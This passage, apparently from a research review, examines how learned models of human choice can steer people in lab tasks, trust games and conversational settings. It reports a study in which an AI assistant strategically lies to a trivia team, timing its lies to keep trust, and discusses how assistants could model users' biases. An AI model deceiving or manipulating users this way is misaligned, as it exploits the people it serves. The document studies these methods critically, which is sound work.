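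The proof assumes that the observer doesn't know the payoffs, so it doesn't apply to the program in the two-button task, which sets the payoffs itself. A chatbot that sees which restaurant a user picks, but not how good the meal was, is closer to the observer in the proof.

Biechy and colleagues show that intervention can reveal confirmation bias, which in their model means that a user who already trusts a machine tends to see its losses as wins. If the observer makes the trusted machine lose every time, an unbiased user eventually leaves, while a strongly biased one stays. The same test can't identify a user who overlooks some wins, because there are no wins to overlook. These mathematical results apply to users who follow a specific learning rule, and the basic version of the test also forces the user to keep playing the machine while it loses.

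### What an exploiter can skip

Someone can exploit a person without separating that person's goals from their errors. Explanations that fit the person's behaviour in every situation all make the same predictions, so an exploiter can use any of them, including the absurd ones. It needs to know how the person will respond to the actions it can take, which it can learn by experimenting, as the university did with its reminders. Understanding the reasons for the person's behaviour is still useful when the exploiter wants to try something new. An exploiter who had only seen Ana and Ben choose between money now and money next week would not know that they respond differently to an offer ten weeks away.

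Judging harm requires knowing the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an AI system overrides a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves their own goals badly. Applying this definition requires a reward function that represents those goals, but the person's behaviour alone doesn't determine one. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system might show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the products, and conclude that they really like the products.

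Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are each due $60 next week, and a company offers each of them $50 now for that payment. All three accept, and the company earns $10 from each. Ana consistently prefers the earlier payment. Ben would have chosen to wait for the $60 if asked ten weeks earlier. Whether Carla made a good deal depends on how likely the $60 was to arrive. The company can make the same profit without knowing which of them it has harmed.

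## Steering people with learned models in controlled experiments

The company in the last example needed to know only that Ana, Ben and Carla would accept its offer to profit from them. Dezfouli and colleagues tested whether a neural network can learn enough about people's responses to steer strangers. For each of three tasks, they trained a network on people doing the task in the ordinary way, trained a policy to steer that network, and then tried the policy on new people.

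### How the policy learns

The method has three stages:

1. A recurrent neural network learns to predict the choices of people who did the task without any steering. This network is the learner model, and its weights don't change after this stage.
2. A second network, the steering policy, practises on the learner model for hundreds of thousands of training steps. It controls what the simulated person earns or sees, and it scores points when the simulated person behaves as intended.
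3. A new person does the task. The learner model no longer makes choices. It reads the person's choices and rewards as they happen, and the policy uses its internal state as a summary of the session so far.

Before each choice in the two-button task, the policy can place a reward on the target side, the other side, both or neither. It picks the option that it estimates will lead to the most target choices over the rest of the session. As in the first section, it must place exactly 25 rewards on each side. Once a side has had 25, it gets no more, and if a side needs a reward on every remaining trial to reach 25, the policy places one there each time.

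Dezfouli and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 simulated choosers that followed Q-learning. The policy had access only to a network that had learned to imitate the Q-learners, not to the Q-learning formula itself. Even so, it got the Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, almost as often as the network did (73.8%).

### Steering people between two buttons

For the human version, the learner model was trained on the choices of 484 people from a dataset published by Dan and Loewenstein. The policy then steered 157 new people, who chose the target side 70% of the time. The figure in simulation was 76.4%, so the effect, measured from 50%, was about a quarter smaller with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new people may have differed from those in the training data. Extrapolation error could also have contributed, since the policy created reward patterns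 that are rare in ordinary play.

We would expect the 50% baseline if people had no preference between the sides. The experiment had no comparison group that faced a simple schedule, such as one with all the target's rewards at the start, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point effect required a neural network.

In simulated sessions, the policy starts with a run of rewards on the target side. When the learner model predicts that the person will almost certainly choose the target again, the policy places rewards on the other side, where the person is unlikely to find them. It also rewards the target less often to save some of its reward budget, and uses more when the person chooses the other side.

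The timing of rewards can lead a person to prefer the target even when the computer places the same number of rewards on each side. Suppose a person chooses the target with a probability of 0.9 on half of the 100 trials and 0.7 on the other half, which gives 80 target choices on average. If the policy places all 25 of each side's rewards in the trials where the probability is 0.9, the person will find an average of 22.5 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other side's. The person is then rewarded on about 28% of target presses (22.5 out of 80) and 12.5% of presses on the other side (2.5 out of 20), so someone who judges the sides by experience will prefer the target.

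The policy uses a different approach for people who alternate. If someone tends to go straight back to the target after trying the other side and getting nothing, the policy places a reward on the other side just after they leave it.

These tactics depend on how the person learns. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested the policy trained for humans against a simulated Q-learner, the target share was only 55.2%. The policy trained for Q-learning reached 58.1% against the model of human players. Both figures come from simulations, but they suggest that a policy needs a reasonably accurate model of how its targets learn.

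### Causing mistakes

In the second task, people watched a sequence of 350 shapes. They had to press a key for one shape, which appeared 90% of the time, but not for the other. The policy's objective was to cause as many mistakes as possible by changing when each shape appeared, without changing how often.

This fixed policy chose shapes based on how far the session had gone and how many of each shape it had shown, not on the person's responses. The learner model had trained on data from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order, and those people had more often failed to hold back late in the session. Putting all 35 of the rare shapes at the end would have backfired, because people would have needed to stay alert only for a short time. The policy therefore spread them across the session, with more towards the end.

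The 139 people who faced the policy made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. That is 23% more errors, but only about two more in 350 trials. Dezfouli and colleagues argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a simple task. They excluded everyone who made 32 or more errors, so their average may omit the people whom the policy affected most.

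### Gaining trust, for profit or fairness

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and decided how many to send to a partner. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the partner returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. The policy played the partner. Its learner model was trained on data from 232 people whose partner repaid at random, and these people generally sent more after a generous repayment.

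Dezfouli and colleagues trained one policy to earn as much as possible as the partner. If a person sends 10 units, the partner receives 30. Returning half costs the partner 15, but each extra unit the person sends later brings in 3. Returning half therefore pays off if it raises later investments by more than 5 units in total, provided the partner keeps the extra money. In the last round, returning money gains the partner nothing. The policy accordingly made high repayments at first, cut them sharply once people had come to trust it, and returned nothing in the last round. When someone sent very little in an early round, it returned up to 75% to encourage them.

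They trained a second policy to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. If the person sends 10 units and gets 10 back, each player ends the round with 20. But if the person sends only 4, they keep 16 and the partner receives 12, so no repayment can make the round equal. Like the first policy, this one had to build trust first and made high repayments in the early rounds.

The profit-seeking policy was tested on 209 people and the fair policy on 155. Compared with a partner who repaid at random, the profit-seeking policy earned significantly more, and the fair policy produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings. Both did slightly worse with people than in simulation. The same method can serve opposite goals because the learner model predicts how people respond, and the policy's reward determines how it uses those predictions.

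### The same weights for everyone

Each learner model was a population model, with the same weights for everybody. In the two-button task and the trust game, the policy adapted to the individual only through the history of the session so far. In the task with the shapes, it did not use that history, so it did not adapt to the individual at all.

The networks were also small. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists 10 units for the two-button task with people, 8 for the shapes task and 3 for the trust game. The experiments are good evidence that someone can steer strangers using a modest model of other people, but they provide no evidence about how much data on the person being steered would help.

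### What steering changes, and whether an auditor could detect it

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied how such policies affect people's choices. It used networks with only four units, which are small enough to analyse mathematically. If somebody repeatedly presses the same button and never gets a reward, the network's preference changes after each press until it settles at a value called a fixed point. A fixed point is an attractor if nearby values also move towards it.

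George and colleagues measured preference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing a given option. In the two-button task, the fixed point for unrewarded presses was −0.24 (a probability of 0.44) without steering and +1.11 (0.75) with it. These values suggest that a long run of failures would normally leave people slightly inclined to switch, but leaves them inclined to stay when a policy has been steering them. The researchers conclude that the policies change the whole pattern of how people respond rather than manipulating them trial by trial.

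The different fixed point may have a simpler explanation. A steering policy creates unusual histories, in which an unrewarded press of the target may often come shortly before a reward. A small network trained on those histories could reach a different fixed point even if the person still learned in the same way. Researchers could check this by running simulated choosers with a learning rule that doesn't change through both kinds of schedule.

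Fixed points can also exaggerate the practical effect, because they describe where a preference would end up if the same event kept happening. When a shape appears only 10% of the time, people rarely see it several times in a row. In a task like the one with the shapes, a fixed point moved from −2.81 to +1.32, which corresponds to a probability rising from 0.06 to 0.79. But the policy of Dezfouli and colleagues caused only about two extra errors in a task of this kind.

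George and colleagues propose an audit based on this method. An auditor would fit a tiny network to each user's records, calculate the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose values fall outside the normal range. The records would need to be long, because Ji-An and colleagues found that fitting a network to one subject takes hundreds of trials. The auditor would also need to know what is normal, since users' values can change without manipulation. For example, if a shop's service improves, its customers may become more willing to return after a bad experience.

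The study's most striking claim is that a person's fixed point before steering predicts how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36% of people resisted the steering, and they had almost no preference at the start. If the relationship holds up, it would give a steerer a reason to collect individual data. But its slope is −0.86 log-odds per log-odds, which suggests that susceptibility means how far the fixed point moved. In that case, much of the correlation could follow from arithmetic alone. If everyone ended at +1.11 wherever they began, a person who started at −1 would move by 2.11 and one who started at 0.5 would move by 0.61, giving a slope of exactly −1. Evidence that the starting point predicts how often a person later chooses the target would be more useful.

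### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein launched a competition in 2019 to find out whether models steer people better than psychological intuition does. Teams submitted ways of placing the 25 rewards on each side in the two-button task. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, who each faced one entry. They assigned more people to the entries that were doing well, so they measured the best ones most precisely.

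There were two tracks, a static one for fixed schedules and a dynamic one for adaptive programs.

About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules satisfy the rules, far too many to test on people. A team could instead use a choice model to search for a schedule that steers simulated people well. *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)* describes the choices of more than 500 people, which the organisers released to help teams calibrate their models. Four hundred of these people had each faced one of 20 random schedules that followed the rules, with 20 people per schedule. The other hundred had played a version in which one side had 33 rewards and the other 17.

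Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that the model-based approach was the most successful. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule came from a model called CATIE and did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

CATIE stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. Trend is a response to whether an option's results are improving or getting worse, inertia is the tendency to repeat the last choice, and exploration is trying options to learn about them. The contingent average differs most from Q-learning. It estimates an option's next reward from what happened earlier after the same sequence of results. For example, if a reward has always followed two misses, a person who has just had two misses expects a reward. Q-learning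 lowers the option's value after every miss, so it predicts that the person is becoming less likely to choose the option just when they expect it to give a reward.

We can estimate the CATIE schedule's target share from other figures from the competition. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared the best fixed schedule with two versions of their adaptive algorithm, described in the first section, which had target shares of 70.4% and 69.2%. The confidence intervals for the difference from the fixed schedule were 3 to 8 percentage points for one version and 2 to 7 for the other. The midpoints of these intervals imply that the fixed schedule's target share was about 65%.

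This result is much better than 50%, but a schedule designed by intuition came close to it. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers of the adaptive algorithm, describes the designers' entries in the static track. They put most of the target's rewards early and delayed many of the other side's rewards until the end. They also assumed that people rarely switch right after winning, so they hid some of the other side's rewards in the trials after a reward on the target. Their best fixed schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner's result.

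The competition therefore supports a limited claim about fixed schedules. A good model beat a less suitable one and did better than intuition in general, but it beat the best intuitive schedule by only about one percentage point.

### A pattern that people try to follow

The adaptive algorithm is called RaCaS, short for "regularity as carrot and stick". Colleagues who tried its designers' fixed schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the designers decided to give people a logic to find.

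RaCaS at first rewards every second press of the target. From the 12th trial, it rewards every third press, then every fourth, and from the 41st trial every fifth. In the last 40 trials, rewards become more frequent again. If the person tries the other side, the algorithm pauses the pattern and resumes it only when they commit to the target again. If they go ten presses without a reward, it switches to an easier pattern to draw them back to the target.

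The algorithm places rewards on the other side at the same moments as rewards on the target, when a person following the pattern will be pressing the target. It leaves any remaining rewards for the other side until the end of the session. People who tried the other side therefore often found nothing and had even less reason to try it again.

The steering reduced people's rewards. On average, they collected no more than the 25 rewards that random pressing would give. People who faced the competition's other entries mostly collected more, with the least biased averaging 30.6 rewards and the rest 28.6.

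Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that regularity itself attracts people. Their result is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the effect of regularity, because RaCaS also hides the other side's rewards. The neural policy of Dezfouli and colleagues hides them too, without a deliberately regular pattern. A direct test would keep the number and rough timing of the rewards the same but scramble the regular pattern. Even if regularity is the cause, the designers of RaCaS say they can't tell whether people liked being able to predict the rewards, felt in control, or were avoiding an option that seemed risky.

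### Two claims to have won

Dan and colleagues conclude that model-based design is the most successful method, but Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that RaCaS, which contains no fitted model, beat every other entry, fixed or adaptive. The announcement had promised separate contests for fixed and adaptive entries, and CATIE produced the best fixed schedule. The claims are compatible if the first applies only to fixed entries.

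Both papers have authors who helped design one of the entries they praise. Ori Plonsky, who co-wrote the results paper, developed CATIE with Ido Erev, and the organisers had announced that they might invite winners to become co-authors. But the organisers collected and published the data for both papers, so other researchers can check the comparisons.

The table shows how the best-documented policies did in the two-button task. The neural policy's results come from a separate experiment with the same rules and a similar pool of online workers.

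| Policy | Type | Basis | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule by the designers of RaCaS | Fixed | Intuition | About 64% |
| CATIE schedule | Fixed | Choice model | About 65% |
| RaCaS | Adaptive | Intuition | 69.8% |
| Neural policy of Dezfouli and colleagues | Adaptive | Choice model | 70% |

Reacting to the person seems to matter more here than having a model. The adaptive policies did about five points better than the fixed ones, whereas using a model instead of intuition changed the result by a point or less. Adapting also helped in simulations by Dan and Loewenstein, where an adaptive policy raised the target share against a Q-learner to 70%, from 64% with their fixed schedule. But an adaptive policy designed for CATIE drew only 52% of the Q-learner's choices, so reacting was of little use when the policy had the wrong model.

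Dan and Loewenstein describe two ways an adaptive policy can improve on a fixed schedule. It can learn what kind of person it is facing, or it can respond to chance events, such as an early press on the wrong side that anyone might have made. Their simulations appear to use a single kind of Q-learner. If so, the six-point improvement came entirely from responding to chance events. The five-point advantage with real people could have the same source, so it isn't evidence that the policies learned anything about individuals.

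The competition also doesn't show that intuition is as good as a model when both can adapt. The designers of RaCaS put a lot of work into one good idea and tested it on themselves and their colleagues. A fair comparison would be with an adaptive policy trained against CATIE or a recurrent network and tested on people from the same pool.

### Small stakes and complete control

People in these experiments had little reason to resist being steered, even if they suspected a trick. In the competition, they received 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward, so an average press was worth about a quarter of a cent. None of the experiments varied the stakes. If more money were involved, people might keep count, test the other side more often or stop playing, or they might follow an apparent pattern more eagerly.

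The sessions were also short, and in 100 presses a policy can exploit a first impression that might fade over a week. The experiments didn't test two things a company would need to know if it wanted to create a lasting habit: whether people still preferred the target side after the steering ended, and whether the same policy would work on them a second time.

The tactic of hiding rewards depends on people having no other way to discover them. That was true in the task, where the policies controlled every reward. A shop controls only its own offers, and its customers can compare prices elsewhere or ask a friend.

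In one respect, though, steering people is harder in the two-button task than in ordinary commerce, because the policy had to put equal rewards on both buttons. A company can simply make the option it wants people to choose cheaper or easier. The equal-reward rule excludes this most obvious means of persuasion, but it lets researchers measure the effect of timing alone.

The difference between laboratory and field results is a reason for caution. RaCaS had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations, while Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges (small changes to how choices are presented) that estimated an average effect of only 0.04 after correcting for the tendency to publish successes. The two figures measure different things, since RaCaS had 100 chances to influence a nearly worthless choice and a typical nudge has one chance to influence a choice that matters. They expect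 that RaCaS could work less well outside the laboratory, but think that better settings and other patterns could make it stronger.

### Fitting the model to the opponent during play

Two studies come closer than the experiments above to comparing an adaptive policy that fits a model to the person with one that doesn't.

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied 25 teams of three students who played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the students saw one another's answers and the assistant's, and each divided points among the four according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points that went to correct answers. The assistant answered correctly 75% of the time for ten rounds and tried to lower the team's score in the remaining 15.

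The AI had to choose when to lie, because students would trust it less after each error they noticed. When it lied, it backed the student with the best record so far if that student was wrong in that round, which made the false answer more believable.

Musaffar and colleagues compared two policies for choosing when to lie. One used a formula for trust with parameters fitted after the tenth round. Before an adjustment that makes each student's trust in the others add up to 1, the average trust in the assistant is

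trust = (1 + a × successes) / (2 + a × successes + b × failures)

where a and b set how much each success and failure counts. Suppose the assistant has been right eight times and wrong twice. If a and b are both 1, trust is 9 / 12 = 0.75, and three lies reduce it to 9 / 15 = 0.60. If failures count three times as much, trust starts at 9 / 16 = 0.56, and the same three lies reduce it to 9 / 25 = 0.36. The fitted values therefore tell the policy how many lies it can afford.

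The other policy relied on a neural network that used who was right in the current round and the results of the last five rounds to predict how students would divide their points. Both policies harmed the teams, but the one with the network harmed them more. The network was also more accurate than the trust formula at predicting how teams it had not trained on divided their points. The trust formula did worse than assuming that everyone received equal points.

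A flexible general model therefore beat a simple model with parameters fitted during play. But one policy planned the whole game while the other looked five rounds ahead, and their goals differed somewhat, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the fitting helped. Musaffar and colleagues also measured the damage by comparing later rounds with each team's first ten, so tired players or harder questions could have caused some of it.

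The second study makes a cleaner comparison. In *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, Veksler, Buchler and colleagues (2020) had people play 50 rounds of a game as an attacker who chooses among four attacks. A computer defender chose among four defences, and the attack's chance of success depended on both choices. For example, the fourth attack succeeded 90% of the time against the first defence and 10% of the time against the fourth. A defender who could predict each attack could therefore stop most of them.

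The study used four defenders, with 40 people facing each:

- The fixed defender always followed the same strategy.
- The mixed defender chose at random, with the probabilities that game theory recommends.
- The tracing defender used the Q-learning rule to track how much the person should value each attack, given the attacks they had chosen and the results. It predicted that they would choose the one with the highest value, and used the best defence against it.
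- The fitted tracing defender did the same, but also kept re-estimating the person's learning rate from their choices so far.

The last two defenders both reacted to the person, but only one fitted a learning rate to that person. Choosing at random would select the best defence 25% of the time. The tracing defender beat this by about seven percentage points and the fitted one by about five, so fitting the learning rate showed no gain in these data.

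This is weak evidence that individual fitting doesn't help. With 40 people per group and 50 choices each, the difference between the two defenders is uncertain by at least three points either way, so the study could easily have missed a small gain. The fitted defender also estimated one parameter from at most 50 choices, and as we saw earlier, small differences between people can take more than 100 choices to detect.

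Neither defender gained much in practice. In this game, the best defence reduces an attack's chance of success by about 50 percentage points compared with the average of the other three. If the defender's other choices were evenly spread, choosing the best defence 7 percentage points more often would prevent only three or four more attacks in every hundred. Earlier simulations had predicted that this approach would stop 10% to 50% more attacks than game theory.

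People may have become less predictable in response. Veksler and colleagues found that the tracing models predicted choices better for people who had faced the fixed or mixed defender than for those who had faced the fitted one. In the last 20 rounds, the fitted defender correctly predicted at least 40% of the choices of ten people. Guessing would be expected to do this for four.

At the other extreme, it predicted no more than 10% of the choices of each of five people. Veksler and colleagues suggest that these players had worked out what the defender would predict and done the opposite. But guessing would produce three or four such people out of 40, so five is hardly more than expected by chance. One of the five avoided the predicted attack 20 times in a row. The probability of doing this by guessing is about 3 in 1,000 for one person, but the probability that at least one person in a group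 of 40 would do it is about 12%.

In a second experiment, the defender hid its ability to predict by playing the fixed or mixed strategy for 30 rounds and using the fitted model only in the last 20. In those last rounds, it predicted at least 40% of choices for 25 out of 40 people after the mixed strategy and 32 out of 40 after the fixed one. Both versions did significantly better than the defender that used the fitted model from the start.

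Veksler and colleagues recommend that defenders conceal their predictions until a critical moment. But when a defender starts using predictions after playing a fixed strategy, its success may have little to do with modelling individuals. If the defender has used the first defence for 30 rounds, most attackers will have learned that the fourth attack nearly always works. Anyone could predict that they will try it again, and switching to the fourth defence would cut that attack's chance of success from 90% to 10% until they noticed the change.

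## What a conversational assistant can learn about its user's decisions

The computer defenders in the last experiment observed each person choose an attack 50 times and whether each attack succeeded. A conversational assistant such as ChatGPT rarely gets such a record. Someone may ask it to compare laptops one week and job offers the next without ever saying what they chose or whether they regretted it. But people also tell an assistant a lot that bandit tasks don't record.

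| | Laboratory experiment | Conversational assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Often 100 or more of the same kind | Few, and mostly of different kinds |
| Options | All known | Only those the user mentions |
| Outcomes | Known after every choice | Usually unknown |
| Reasons | Rarely recorded | Often stated |
| Personal history | A few facts, such as age | Whatever the user has revealed, sometimes over months |
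| Further questions | Mostly set in advance | Possible at any time |

Most of the methods described so far need repeated choices with known outcomes. One decision with an unknown result is not enough to estimate a learning rate, for example. A user's stated reasons can supply some of the missing information. A user who writes that they would rather lose a deposit than move house again reveals in one sentence what might take dozens of choices to infer. But what people say about themselves can be a poor guide to what they do, as Frey and colleagues found for risk-taking.

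An assistant can also ask questions, which gives it some of the control that adaptive questioning requires. It can return to a topic weeks later to see whether the user's answer has changed.

### Ways to build a model of the user

The simplest way to model a particular user's decisions is to put the user's own words in the context window, the text a language model takes as input for its reply, though the result is still a population model.

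Long histories take a lot of computation to process, so an assistant can instead store a summary and add it to later conversations. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM-X* that commercial assistants typically personalise their replies by adding information about the user to the prompt. A summary loses detail, and any mistake in it will affect every later conversation that uses it.

A developer can also fine-tune a model on one user's data, for example by learning a separate vector for that user, as in the chess models. Only this method produces an individual model in the strict sense.

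Finally, a model can infer traits such as anxiety or agreeableness from what someone writes and use them to predict choices. This could work even for decisions the user has never discussed. But it adds a second source of error, because the model may misjudge the trait and the trait may predict the choice poorly.

### Predicting biased choices after a chat

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested whether a language model can predict a biased decision from a conversation. Each of the 1,648 participants chatted with a bot and then answered one of six decision problems from earlier studies.

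Three of the decisions tested framing effects:

- A rescue plan, with the results described as lives saved or as deaths.
- Two restaurants, with the distances given in miles or in minutes.
- A car or public transport, with or without a note about carbon emissions.

The others tested status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. People decided how to divide a road safety budget, whether to keep or change an inherited investment, or whether to stay in a teaching job. Some people saw one option described as the current arrangement, and others saw no option described that way.

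The chat beforehand covered an unrelated subject, such as music. Some people answered easy yes-or-no questions. Others had to compare four artists, each described in terms of the ones before, and remember the details of the last one. The second kind of chat took much more mental effort and made some biases stronger. The framing of the rescue plan and the note about emissions had significant effects only after this harder chat. Status quo bias appeared after both kinds of chat in the budget and job decisions, but not in the investment decision. There was no significant effect in the restaurant decision either.

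Pilli and Nallur then had GPT-4.1 predict each person's choice from three amounts of information: the decision problem alone, the problem with personal details such as age and employment, and both of these with the chat. Adding up the results for all 30 experimental groups gives these accuracies:

| Decision | People | Problem only | With personal details | With details and chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
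| Rescue plan | 177 | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Restaurant | 195 | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Transport | 176 | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Budget | 377 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Investment | 327 | 28% | 61% | 76% |
| Teaching job | 396 | 62% | 58% | 56% |
| All | 1,648 | 52% | 60% | 64% |

The chat raised overall accuracy by about four percentage points. The whole gain came from the transport and investment decisions, and accuracy on the other four fell by about one point. The earlier rise from 52% to 60% doesn't measure the value of personal details alone, because the model was also instructed to answer as a study participant.

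Accuracy improved far more in one group of 44 people, but the model had not learned to tell them apart. These people had the harder chat and chose between the car and public transport without the note about emissions. Accuracy rose from 13.6% with only the problem to 43.2% with personal details and 86.4% with the chat. The model predicted public transport for all 44 when given only the problem, and the car for all 44 when given the chat. In fact, 38 of them had chosen the car.

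The results also imply that 116 of the 176 people who faced the transport decision chose the car. Always predicting "car" would have been right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the model was when it had the chat.

### The person or the situation?

Pilli and Nallur checked where the improvement came from by replacing people's replies in the chat with random text while keeping the bot's questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed, so most of the gain can't have come from what people said.

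The bot's questions still showed whether a person had been through the easy or the harder chat. That could help the model predict the transport decision, where the harder chat made the bias stronger. It can't explain the improvement on the investment decision, where the kind of chat made no clear difference to people's choices and accuracy rose by a similar amount after both kinds. More likely, having any chat in the prompt moved the model towards the answer most people give.

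This was a hard test for the model because the researchers deliberately chose conversation topics unrelated to the decision. A real assistant often hears about the decision itself. The experiment therefore shows only that these conversations revealed very little about a person's choices, not that conversations in general reveal nothing.

It also can't show whether a model has found an individual's bias, because each person saw only one version of one decision. Someone who stays at their current college may have a status quo bias or may simply prefer that college. To find out, someone would have to show the same person both versions, perhaps weeks apart so that they don't notice. An assistant with memory could do this, but nobody tried it in these studies.

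At the group level, GPT-4.1 reproduced all six biases that people showed across the two kinds of chat, but it also showed a bias in three of the six cases where people had none. Its biases were usually much stronger than people's. After the easy chat, the note about emissions had an effect of 0.2 on people and 2.2 on the model, on a scale where 0.8 counts as large. The newer GPT-5 did worse with the same prompt and matched people on whether a bias was present in only four of the 12 cases.

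### Copies built from surveys and interviews

A longer and more personal record should reveal more than a chat about music. A digital twin is a language model that receives such a record and answers new questions as the person would. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) made twins of 2,058 Americans, who each spent almost two and a half hours answering 500 questions. Each twin received one person's answers about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and had to predict that person's responses in 16 experiments on biases and a study of which products people would buy at various prices.

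Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, also used interviews. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, following a script about their lives and opinions and choosing follow-up questions. AI twins of the participants then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers topics such as politics, religion and family. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than those available in 2024. Five authors co-founded or own shares in companies that work on such simulations.

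Both teams asked people the same questions again about two weeks later or more, to see how consistent they were.

| | Toubia and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the twins predicted | Answers to bias experiments, and purchases | Mostly opinions |
| Simple baseline | 59.2% (random guessing) | 59.3% (most common answer) |
| Accuracy of the twins | 71.7% | 72.8% |
| People's own consistency | 81.7% | 79.5% |
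| Twins' accuracy divided by people's consistency | 88% | 92% |
| Share of the gap from baseline to consistency that the twins closed | 56% | 67% |

The twins are further from perfect than figures of 88% and 92% suggest. Random guessing would score 72% by the same measure in the study by Toubia and colleagues, partly because the measure gives credit for close answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is 83% accurate. The share of the gap closed is more informative because it gives no credit for what a simple baseline achieves. Even so, a perfect model could score higher than people's own consistency, as the noise ceiling calculation showed.

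In Park and colleagues' study, most of the improvement required detailed personal data. Twins given only demographic facts such as age, race and political orientation reached 60.4% accuracy, hardly better than always giving the most common answer. Twins given only interviews reached 69.4%, those given only surveys reached 69.3%, and those given both reached 72.8%.

Removing a random 80% of each interview, which left about 1,300 words on average, lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the interviews with bullet-point summaries lowered it to 68.7%. A summary stored by an assistant could therefore keep most of the useful information, although few users describe their lives as broadly as these interviewees did.

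### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared the twins with a model that knew nothing about the person, which Toubia and colleagues hadn't done. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes towards hiring by algorithm.

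| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| The question only | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Individual data raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and demographic facts accounted for nearly all of that gain. The correlation, which measures how well the twins distinguish people who give high answers from those who give low ones, more than doubled but remained weak.

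A model's accuracy improves when it captures what people have in common, but its correlation across people depends only on how well it captures their differences. If nearly everyone rates a policy 5 or 6 out of 7, a model that always answers 5 will be accurate without distinguishing anyone. A model can also distinguish people better without being more accurate. Peng and colleagues describe two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins that both answer 3 are each off by one point, as are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

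Which measure matters depends on the purpose. A charity that can afford to contact only a tenth of its supporters needs to rank them, while an assistant deciding whether to show one user an offer needs to predict how that user will respond. Even a perfect ranking of supporters by how likely they are to give wouldn't show which of them would give only if contacted, as the financial aid reminders illustrated.

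The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the real person. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) warn that models of human behaviour can drift towards "average" subjects. They are now including people's personal details and questionnaire scores in the training of such models, which the Psych-201 study did not do.

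Better training may not be enough to predict a person's answers accurately. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on up to 650 other people's answers to the same question it had to predict. Even when the model also had all 500 of a person's earlier answers, the correlation between predicted and actual answers stayed below 0.29. This suggests that earlier answers contain limited information about how someone will answer new questions, although a better method might find more.

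The twins made by Park and colleagues were much more individual. With both the interview and the survey, they agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a model that had no personal information 64% of the time. The newer language model could be one reason, but Peng and colleagues found little benefit from switching to other recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Another likely reason is that the records were more closely related to the questions. The survey record included answers to other questions from the General Social Survey. The interviews directly contained the answers to about one in ten questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about many subjects that the earlier survey had not covered. In Cross-Centaur, too, a person's record helped mainly with similar tasks.

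### From opinions to decisions

The higher scores for opinions don't carry over to choices about money. Park and colleagues also had people play five economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with only demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey, a difference that was not significant. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28.

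The predictions for the games had little room to improve, because people's own choices differed by an average of 0.21 when they played again. Still, two hours of conversation and a long survey did not improve them. Fine-tuning the model on other people's choices reduced the error to 0.24, but the model did this by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

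The twins also missed several of the biases that Toubia and colleagues tested. About 45% of people refused a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that would protect them from a flu with a 10% risk, while only 4% of the twins did. In a repeated guessing task, about 30% of people and all of the twins followed the best strategy. The twins showed the opposite of the sunk cost fallacy, in which people stick with something because they have already paid for it. They did reproduce other biases, including a framing effect and a tendency to care more about saving a given amount on a cheap item than on an expensive one.

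Some of these successes may come from descriptions of the experiments in the language model's training data. Peng and colleagues found that their twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to accept whichever option is preselected) in a famous published experiment, but none in a new one where people did show it. Like CORE, the twins failed to reproduce the decoy effect. Anyone looking for new ways to exploit a user would need predictions for unfamiliar situations, where these twins were least reliable.

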